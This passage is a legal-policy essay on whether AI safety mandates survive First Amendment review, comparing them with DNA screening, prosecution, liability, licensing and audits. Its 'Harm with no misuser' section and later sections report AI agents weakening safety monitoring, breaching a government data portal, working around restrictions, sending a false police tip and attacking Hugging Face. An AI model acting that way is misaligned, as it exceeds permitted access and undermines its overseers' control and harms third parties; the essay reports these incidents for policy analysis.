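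A rough calculation for biological attacks shows how strong this argument could be. IFP wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). Suppose that half of would-be attackers use American models whose safeguards stop 90 percent of them, and the rest use something the mandate does not cover. The mandate alone then stops 45 percent of attackers, while screening alone stops 72 percent if each attacker places one order with a random supplier. Together they stop about 85 percent. Screening is more effective under *Ashcroft*'s comparison of each measure alone, even though adding the mandate would stop a further 13 percent of all attackers.

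The state could reply that the 72 percent is only a goal for 2030. That reply may not be enough, because the well-publicized blocking scheme the Court relied on in *Playboy* did not fully exist either. But the Court had no evidence that the scheme would fail, whereas IFP's findings give the state specific evidence of gaps in screening.

A state could also argue that screening partly depends on the mandate. SecureBio tested whether a model would help evade DNA checks, and a model that helped would make screening less effective. The 72 percent figure therefore depends on models refusing such requests, which a mandate might require.

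Screening also does nothing about cyberattacks, so a developer challenging a law that covers both dangers would have to propose patching as well. The state would then need to show that screening and patching together leave serious gaps. Its evidence would be strongest for attacks that move faster than organizations can patch.

The developer could still question how much the mandate itself achieves. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though participants who used them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP expects later models to help more, but a state relying on that expectation would need newer results.

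### Where filters do fit AI

The older cases apply much more directly when the person who might be harmed is the user. If a legislature banned sexual or violent chatbot output for everyone, a developer could propose a setting that lets adults turn such output off. An adult who finds a violent story upsetting can stop reading or change the setting, much as the householder in *Rowan* could stop the mail.

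Parents can do the same for children. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, so a judge could treat them as an existing alternative. A state defending a broader restriction would need evidence that informed parents can't make the controls work, for example because children switch to another chatbot. *Erznoznik* helps the state somewhat by recognizing that minors may lack an adult's full capacity to choose and that their age matters, but it also holds that minors have significant First Amendment rights.

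User-side filtering does not always address the harms of sexual output. If a student asks an image generator for a fake nude picture of a classmate, the student wants the picture, but it harms the classmate. Parental controls on the classmate's account would not prevent this.

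## Prosecuting the people who misuse AI

Most serious misuse of AI is already a crime. Federal statutes forbid breaking into computers, possessing biological agents as weapons, supporting terrorist groups and committing fraud over electronic networks, whether or not the offender uses AI. A developer challenging a safety mandate can therefore propose that the government prosecute misusers without restricting everyone else's access to the model.

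Some of these laws apply before anyone gets hurt. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old under the biological weapons law. *Butler County Man Charged with Receiving a Firearm and Ammunition* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes a charge against a 21-year-old who allegedly received a gun with reason to believe it would be used to commit a felony or an act of terrorism. But both men allegedly possessed something dangerous. Someone who only asks an AI model how to culture a pathogen has usually committed no crime, so prosecutors may have to wait until that person does something more.

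### Punishing the offender instead of the speaker

The developer's best precedent is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In 1993, someone secretly recorded a cell phone call in which the president of a Pennsylvania teachers' union talked of blowing off school board members' front porches. Jack Yocum, who led a local taxpayers' group, found the tape in his mailbox, and the radio host Frederick Vopper played it on air. Federal law banned both intercepting calls and knowingly disclosing intercepted ones. Nobody found out who had made the recording, so the union officials on the call sued Yocum and Vopper.

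The government argued that a ban on disclosure gives people less reason to intercept calls. The Supreme Court voted six to three not to apply the ban to Yocum and Vopper. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the "normal method of deterring unlawful conduct" is to punish whoever commits it. If the penalties deter too few people, the legislature can raise them. He thought it would be "quite remarkable" to suppress a law-abiding person's speech to deter someone else's crime.

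A developer would compare itself to the radio host, since it has broken no law and someone else misused its AI. The argument might work even against a content-neutral mandate. Stevens accepted that the wiretap law was content-neutral but still demanded a "need of the highest order", and Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that this amounted to strict scrutiny.

The comparison is limited because Stevens was protecting the publication of truthful information about a public controversy, and two of the six justices in the majority stressed how narrow the holding was. The broadcast also came after the interception and could at most have rewarded it, whereas a model's answer comes before the crime and may supply the means. Stevens also allowed for rare exceptions, such as *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which upheld a ban on distributing child pornography, and noted that the speech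 in such cases had minimal value. A state could argue that a recipe for nerve gas has minimal value too, but it could hardly argue this about virology in general.

The justices also disagreed about how often eavesdroppers go unidentified. The parties had listed 206 court cases involving illegal interception, and the eavesdropper was wholly unknown in only five. Stevens took this as evidence that investigators can usually find the offender. Rehnquist called it "voodoo statistics", because people rarely bring a case when they don't know whom to accuse. Rehnquist was right about the bias, and it would affect any count of AI crimes based on court records.

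### Hidden offenses and visible ones

*Burson v. Freeman* (1992) is the state's best precedent. Tennessee banned campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Mary Rebecca Freeman, the treasurer of a city council campaign, argued that the state could rely on its existing laws against intimidating voters and interfering with elections. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the ban covered only campaign speech, but upheld it by five votes to three.

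Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four justices, thought the existing laws dealt with "only the most blatant and specific attempts" to interfere. He wrote that voter intimidation and election fraud succeed because they are hard to detect. Tennessee also kept police away from the polls so that they would not seem to be pressuring voters, and many offenses would therefore go unseen.

In *McCullen*, the police watched the clinics and knew the regular protesters. The Supreme Court distinguished *Burson* on that ground, describing obstruction and harassment at clinics as "anything but subtle". Massachusetts lost *McCullen* even though it faced an easier test than the strict scrutiny Tennessee had survived in *Burson*. When the proposed alternative is prosecution, the facts about enforcement may matter more than the level of scrutiny.

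*Burson* is weaker authority than it looks, though. Justice Antonin Scalia supplied the fifth vote but reasoned differently, arguing that sidewalks near polling places had not traditionally been open to campaigning on election day. Blackmun excused Tennessee from producing much evidence because all 50 states restricted access to polling places, and most of the laws dated from the 1890s. A footnote limited this lighter burden of proof to speech that interferes with voting itself. Stevens pointed out in dissent that the state's only witness had given no reason for banning campaigning outside the building. American AI safety mandates date only from 2025, so a state defending one could use Blackmun's reasoning about hidden crimes but would probably need more evidence than Tennessee produced.

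Together, the two cases suggest that a judge would want to know whether anyone can detect people who misuse AI, identify them, reach them, and deter or stop them in time.

### Detecting and identifying misusers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask and from which accounts. Some misusers are therefore more like the clinic protesters than the people who intimidate voters unseen. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of accounts it considers higher risk and applies stricter limits to them. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

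A misuser can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would give about a 51 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915⁸). Real attempts are not independent, and each failure gives the company another chance to notice, though noticing is far from certain. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained such help from four leading chatbots.

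Developers catch some of the people who seriously misuse their models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The company noticed the campaign that September, closed the accounts and alerted the authorities, but a few intrusions had already succeeded.

Nobody keeps such logs when people run an open model on their own computers. Investigators then have only the traces of the attack, as in any other hacking case. Open models recently trailed closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, though AISI warns that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

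Better detection can also discourage lawful speech. If prosecution works only when companies read users' conversations and pass suspicious ones to the police, a novelist or a nurse may stop asking about poisons. Blocking on request raised a similar problem in *Playboy*, since it might have silenced more speech as more households used it. A developer proposing prosecution as an alternative would have to specify how much monitoring it would involve.

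### Reaching them in time

Recent ransomware cases show how long prosecution can take when the offender is abroad. Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian living in Barcelona, spent 2021 attacking companies in the United States, Canada and Australia with software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He then joined a second group, Hive, one of whose attacks left a hospital unable to admit new patients. Greig (2026) reports in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* that he was arrested in Spain in June 2024 and sentenced to 70 months in October 2026. His indicted co-conspirator, Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, is still free despite the $11 million reward that Pogorelec (2026) mentions in *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator*.

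The arrest came about three years after the first attacks, and the sentence about five years after them. These attacks largely predate capable AI agents, so the case is evidence about foreign hackers in general. A hacker whose government protects him is even harder to arrest. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to a state-backed group, but American prosecutors can't make China hand anyone over.

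Punishment also deters little if the offender expects to die. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. Federal investigators found that the man who bombed a Palm Springs fertility clinic that May had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Both men died at the scene, so no court could try them.

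AI may also shorten the time available to stop an attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. They did so without human help in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

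The test conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A developer would say that the results are therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do to a real company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

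A state could still use the results. Someone who steals the weights or defeats the safeguards would have a model much like the one the institute tested, and so might anyone if open models catch up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the findings by telling organizations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The low cost matters because the money and skill required used to keep many people from attempting such attacks. If AI removes both barriers, deterrence will depend more on fear of punishment. Police also have little time to stop an attack that takes an afternoon.

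### Crimes for which prosecution may be enough

There is still a good case for prosecution. It punishes people who meant to do harm, after a trial with strong protections for the accused, and it doesn't restrict the student or the vaccine researcher. A duty to block dangerous answers affects every user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Roberts made the same point about injunctions in *McCullen*.

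Prosecution can also be quick when the offender is within reach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026) reports that Cameron Wagenius, a 22-year-old who had been stationed in Texas, received 70 months in prison and must repay $294,978 after conspiring to hack telecommunications companies and threatening to release their data. Police sometimes also act before an attack. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center in The Hague, reports that police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI.

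Fraud charges extend the law's reach. A Ukrainian member of the Conti ransomware group, which infected the computers of more than 1,000 victims, received four years in prison for conspiring to commit wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026). Investigators can also break up a group without catching every member, as the FBI did with Hive after months of work.

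Prosecution may be enough for crimes that happen often and do limited damage. Prosecutors will miss many fraudsters, but each conviction stops one and warns others, and courts can order offenders to repay some of the losses. A state that required developers to block every answer useful for fraud would struggle to explain why it had not tried harder to catch fraudsters.

But SB 53 mostly leaves such crimes out, because it targets single incidents with mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An FBI official put the losses from Stryzhak's groups at more than $100 million across many attacks. So the best evidence for relying on prosecution comes from crimes well below the law's threshold. For crimes above it, a conviction years later would make up for very little of the harm, and a deterrence rate acceptable for fraud might be far too low.

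### What a regulator would need to count

Massachusetts could not back up its claim that it had tried prosecution. A state can avoid this mistake by collecting figures before it passes an AI mandate.

| What to count | What it would show |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks and serious attempts, including unsolved ones | How much misuse the police know about |
| Misusers identified, and how | Whether offenders are hidden or easy to find |
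| Suspects whom police can arrest or extradite | Whether charges would lead to a trial |
| Developers' reports to the police, and the results | Whether officials used the leads they had |
| Time from the first dangerous request to the harm and to an arrest | Whether the police could have acted sooner |

Any measure of how often misusers are caught has to start with incidents, for the reason Rehnquist gave. Suppose that criminals use AI in 1,000 serious intrusions in a year, investigators identify the attackers in 200 of them, and prosecutors bring charges in 60. Someone searching court records would find only those 60 cases, each with a known defendant, which would make misusers look easy to catch. But investigators would have identified the attackers in only 20 percent of the intrusions, and prosecutors would have brought charges in 6 percent.

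Federal prosecutors handle many computer crimes, so a state should count their cases too and explain why its own officials brought few. It should also say whether it considered heavier sentences or more investigators, because Stevens named tougher penalties as the obvious remedy for weak deterrence. Because the test compares the mandate with its alternatives, the state needs some evidence that the mandate would work better than prosecution. If most serious misusers use foreign open models, neither prosecution nor a mandate on American developers would stop many of them.

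There may be no past cases of the worst attacks. The state would then have to rely on foiled plots, how often police catch people planning comparable crimes without AI, and tests of what the models can do. Developers' own assessments could help. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The AI Security Institute said its December results supported that rating for both Astra models. A company that has given its own model this rating would find it hard to argue in court that the danger is speculative.

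### Harm with no misuser

Prosecution is no alternative when nobody intended the harm. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI also described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

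Anthropic disclosed similar behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to U.S. government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A person who did that on purpose might face charges, but no one had asked for this tip, so the police had nobody to charge.

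Computer-crime law generally applies only to people who intended to gain access without permission. Prosecutors could charge someone who knowingly let an AI agent break into a network, but not someone who gave the agent an ordinary task without knowing what it would do. In the second case, the principle in *Bartnicki* would not help the developer, because it assumes there is an offender to punish. The developer would have to propose another less restrictive alternative, such as damages or voluntary testing. Strict scrutiny would also be harder to obtain, because the harm does not depend on anyone reading the model's output.

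The reported harm has been small so far, and Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal. The delays are more troubling. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip. SB 53 might not have required a report of either event, because it makes loss of control reportable only when someone is killed or injured. A state that wants evidence about agents before a disaster would need a broader definition of a reportable incident.

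## Liability after harm versus approval before release

A developer challenging a pre-deployment approval rule could argue that ordinary tort law is a less restrictive alternative, because companies could release models when they choose and anyone harmed could sue for damages. Approval rules are more vulnerable to this argument than any other safety mandate because they let an official keep a model from everyone before anything has gone wrong. The state's main reply, drawn from economics, is that the threat of damages does little to deter a company from taking a small risk of causing a loss far larger than it could pay.

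### Approval as a prior restraint

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to go to court and prove the board wrong, and couldn't show the film in the meantime, however long the case took. The Court said that a censor who wants to block a film must go to court within a short fixed period and prove that the film is unprotected, and that the judge must then rule promptly.

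Mark and Scher draw four requirements for AI licensing from *Freedman* and related cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Promptness may be the hardest to meet. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by interpreting it to include deadlines, 14 days for officials to start a court case and 60 more to finish it. Mark and Scher warn that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. A legislature could treat a model as approved once the deadline passes, but a dangerous model would then be approved if the agency missed the deadline.

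If the Senate negotiators' draft makes a developer sue to undo a stopped release, it could also create a constitutional problem, because *Freedman* required the government to be the one to go to court.

Later cases allow licensing more readily. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's lead opinion did not require the city to go to court to deny a license, partly because officials were not passing judgment on particular films or books. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that *Freedman* does not apply to a content-neutral permit rule for large events in parks. Mark and Scher conclude that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards. That is slightly too broad, since *Thomas* still required adequate standards and effective review by a court. A rule that let an agency refuse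 any model it considered "unsafe", without defining the word, could fail even if it were otherwise neutral.

Supporters of approval can reply that governments already require permission to sell a new drug, carry passengers in a new type of aircraft or run a nuclear reactor, because these can be dangerous. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests likewise look for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, and they contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They also cite *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which a federal appeals court upheld a registration requirement for sellers of trading software. The software told customers when to buy and sell, and the court saw little difference between a person following those signals mechanically and a machine doing so. But registration is much milder than approval, because no official has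 to decide whether the software is good enough to sell.

Mark and Scher concede that guarding against biological misuse will probably require filtering text by content, and that safety training can have side effects on what a model says about unrelated subjects, including politics. A developer could use both points to argue that approving a model isn't like certifying an aircraft. The side effects alone probably wouldn't trigger strict scrutiny, since they are incidental and no official chose them. The filtering is a bigger problem, because an agency that refuses a model over what it will tell users about pathogens is doing something close to what Maryland's censors did, even if its reasons are good.

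### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of the two approaches in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that the choice depends on how much the company and the regulator each know about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

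Liability works well when a company understands its own risks better than officials do, because the company can choose its own precautions. Frontier developers usually know more about their models than any agency, but they can miss a great deal. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports that OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about the incidents. If that is right, officials may not know enough to judge a model well, which weakens the case for requiring approval before release and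 strengthens the case for requiring companies to report such incidents.

Companies that expect to escape lawsuits have less reason to be careful. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would have to find out which model the attacker used, which is hard with open models, and show that its help made a difference. The developer could also argue that the attacker's crime rather than the model was the legal cause of the harm.

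Liability is cheap to run when accidents are rare, because courts get involved only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the careful ones. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for most industries, since only a few companies train frontier models.

Shavell thought that differences in knowledge and administrative costs generally favored liability, while the chance that injurers could not pay for the harm or would escape suit favored regulation. He concluded that society should usually combine the two. A court applying strict scrutiny asks the narrower question of whether liability would work at least as well as the mandate, and the answer depends most on the company's ability to pay.

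### A loss larger than the developer

Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a loss H in a given year, and its developer is worth W. The expected loss to the public is pH. If victims always sue and win, the developer expects to pay p × min(W, H), because it cannot pay more than it is worth. When H is larger than W, the developer's expected payment falls short of the public's expected loss by p(H − W). Economists call the result underdeterrence. If victims win only a fraction s of the time, the developer expects to pay p × s × min(W, H), and the gap grows.

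In June, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. A hypothetical developer worth that much has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss, equivalent to about 500,000 deaths valued at $10 million each.

| | Cost to the public | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss or damages per year | $5 billion | $965 million |
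| Yearly saving from a safeguard that halves the risk | $2.5 billion | About $480 million |
| Same saving if victims win half the time | $2.5 billion | About $240 million |

If the safeguard costs $2 billion a year, its benefit to the public justifies the expense, but liability gives the developer no financial reason to buy it. A law requiring the safeguard would work better.

The example favors liability, because victims can't collect a company's market value. Anthropic's stock-offering documents showed $16.3 billion in revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Much of the company's value therefore depends on investors' hopes for later profits, and a catastrophe could destroy that value before any trial. The company also warned that delaying a release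 for more testing could hurt its competitive position. A rule that binds its rivals too would reduce that disadvantage, whereas liability leaves each company to decide alone whether to risk falling behind.

On the other hand, the formula leaves out reputation and executives' own desire not to kill people. The gap also disappears for smaller losses. SB 53 counts $1 billion in property damage as a catastrophe, and a company worth $965 billion can pay that in full. A state can therefore use the argument only for the largest harms, or for developers with few assets. This is a problem for the existing laws, because their $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller companies, which liability deters least, from the heaviest duties.

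### Insurance, strict liability and near misses

A developer could answer that the state should improve liability law before requiring approval for releases. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He favors strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller harms that could have been much worse.

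Insurance would close the gap in the example if a developer could buy enough of it. A policy covering the full $5 trillion would cost at least $5 billion a year. The safeguard would cut that premium by about $2.5 billion, so the developer would pay $2 billion for the safeguard. But Anthropic told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its insurance didn't fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The state could also point to nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover roughly $16 billion, but Congress has never let that replace licensing.

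Compulsory insurance can also become a form of prior approval. If a company may not release a model without insurance, an insurer can block the release by declining coverage, just as an agency can by refusing a license, and the insurer has no duty to explain why. The village of Skokie, Illinois, tried to require $350,000 of insurance from American Nazis who wanted to march there, and they couldn't get it. A federal appeals court ruled for the marchers in *Collin v. Smith* (1978). Requiring only the insurance that is reasonably available would be safer constitutionally, but it would leave most of a $5 trillion loss uncovered.

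Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the usual negligence rule, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when the technology is new and nobody agrees on what reasonable care involves. Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. This would help victims win, which would raise s in the formula but leave W unchanged.

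His proposal on punitive damages deals with W directly. Courts would make a company pay extra for a smaller accident that it can afford when the same carelessness could have caused a catastrophe that it can't. In the example, liability leaves out about $4 billion a year in expected harm (0.001 × ($5 trillion − $965 billion)). If the developer also has a 10 percent chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million in damage, a court would have to add about $40 billion to the damages for each near miss. The developer could pay that, so it would have good reason to buy the safeguard.

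The proposal is clever, but $40 billion in punitive damages would be about 4,000 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The Court lets judges and juries consider potential harm too, which helps Weil. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all of the $40 billion reflects danger to such people. A legislature could instead try large civil penalties payable to the state, which face a different constitutional limit. Either approach requires near misses that share a cause with the catastrophe. Escapes by AI agents may provide them, but the first serious attempt at an AI-designed pandemic might succeed, with no near miss before it.

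### Counting a law that nobody has passed

A court can probably treat an improved liability system as a less restrictive alternative even if no legislature has enacted it. In both *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court counted alternatives that the government had not yet tried. A state that proves only that today's tort law is too weak has therefore not shown that an improved version would be too weak as well.

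The alternative still has to be available, so the fair comparison is with the best liability law the state could actually pass. A state can adopt strict liability or require a moderate amount of insurance by itself, but it can't create trillions of dollars in insurance capacity or lift the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The state could show that even the best available law falls short for the largest losses, using little more than the developer's accounts and its statements to investors. Lawyers write statements to investors cautiously to protect the company, so a judge shouldn't read them as forecasts. But it would be awkward for a developer to argue in court that insurance is an adequate substitute for regulation after telling investors that insurers might be unable to cover a disaster.

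### When damages themselves restrict speech

To count as a less restrictive alternative, liability also has to burden less speech than approval does. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury awarded a city official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained minor errors about the treatment of civil rights protesters. The Supreme Court threw out the award, which was a thousand times the maximum fine for criminal libel in Alabama, and wrote that fear of damages may be "markedly more inhibiting" than fear of prosecution. Public officials who sue for libel must now prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

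A developer facing unlimited damages could have strong reasons to block useful answers. Suppose an answer is worth $100 to a researcher and earns the developer 10 cents, but has a 1 in 10 million chance of contributing to a $100 million accident. The expected harm is $10, so the answer does more good than harm. But the developer would lose $9.90 on average by giving it, so it would refuse. An approval rule that allowed such answers would burden speech less than full liability would.

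Weil's reforms make this constitutional problem worse when the harm comes from a model's words. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault, and allowed punitive damages only against speakers who lied or were reckless about the truth. A court might not extend these defamation rules to instructions for making a weapon. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let a murder victim's family sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help killers, and a developer that tries to block dangerous requests has no such intent.

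Recent chatbot cases leave the issue unsettled. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she allowed product-liability claims based on the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not on the ideas it expressed. The same week, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT's false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, partly because Walters could not show that the company was negligent.

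Lyons (2026) reports in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that *Garcia v. Character Technologies* has since settled. He thinks strict scrutiny should have applied because the mother claimed that the chatbot's words had caused her son's death, regardless of how her lawyers labeled the claim. He relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected protesters who picketed a soldier's funeral from a suit for emotional distress. The comparison is imperfect because the Court stressed that the picketers were speaking about public issues in a public place, neither of which is true of a private chat with a teenager. But if Lyons is right, a state could not easily make developers pay for dangerous answers, so liability would be a poor alternative to a rule about those answers. Liability would remain a good alternative for harm from agents' actions, such as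 breaking into a hospital's network.

### Lawsuits to stop development

Plaintiffs are already asking courts to act before a catastrophe. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the request as a bar on more capable systems and on AI that researches such systems autonomously.

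The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs treat violations of other laws as unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

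Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, which explains why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The law doesn't give private plaintiffs damages, so this case wouldn't compensate anyone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, along with incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. No defendant had responded and no court had ruled by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster.

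States have filed narrower cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, and in September asked for a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The motion, still pending in mid-November, would bar new models without outside oversight. California's suit, over the Hugging Face attack, asks for civil penalties and an order to fix the danger. It concerns completed attacks and the security of OpenAI's testing, so it is easier to prove, and less of a threat to speech, than a suit seeking a general freeze.

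These suits complicate a developer's argument that liability is the milder measure. If liability includes a court order against releasing a model, it is no longer purely a remedy after harm. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court treats injunctions as classic prior restraints, so such an order could face a heavier constitutional burden than a licensing statute with clear standards. If liability means only damages, it can't stop the release of a model that everyone knows to be dangerous.

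### Tests and audits

Requiring developers to test models or hire auditors avoids much of the difficulty with both liability after harm and approval before release. The developer still decides when to release, so no official delays speech. The requirement also applies before any harm occurs, whether or not the developer could pay for a disaster.

| | Liability | Testing and audits | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
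| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | An agency |
| Works if the loss exceeds the developer's worth | Poorly | Yes, but a bad result may not stop release | Yes |
| Main speech problem | Damages for protected answers | Publishing opinions about risk | Prior restraint |

A court should find testing and audit duties much easier to uphold than a requirement of approval before release. These duties mostly regulate conduct, and they also make liability more effective. The developer and the state learn more about the risk from test results, and a victim could use a failed test to show that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

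This makes it harder for a state to defend an approval requirement. Its opponent can propose mandatory tests combined with strict liability and insurance, which is much stronger than today's tort law. The state would have to show that some developers would release a model despite alarming test results, and that the threat of damages could not deter them. The loss calculation helps show that damages could not deter them. To show that developers would release anyway, the state would need evidence of companies ignoring their own tests, along the lines of California's allegation that OpenAI kept experimenting despite signs of inadequate safeguards.

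A legislature could also require developers to file their test results a few weeks before release, and let the government ask a judge to block a particular model. The government would have to sue and prove the danger, as *Freedman* requires, and the model would be released on schedule unless a judge intervened. Such a law is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one that keeps every model off the market until an agency approves it, but it depends on officials being able to review the results and build a case within those few weeks.

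## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

AI developers began promising to test their models and publish safety policies in 2023, about two years before any American state required it. A developer challenging a safety mandate can argue that the industry already does what the law requires. The state can answer that governments relied on these promises first and that they proved inadequate. That answer matters because Massachusetts lost *McCullen* largely for failing to show that it had seriously tried less restrictive measures.

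### What the companies promised

In July 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect unreleased model weights. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research AI's risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change.

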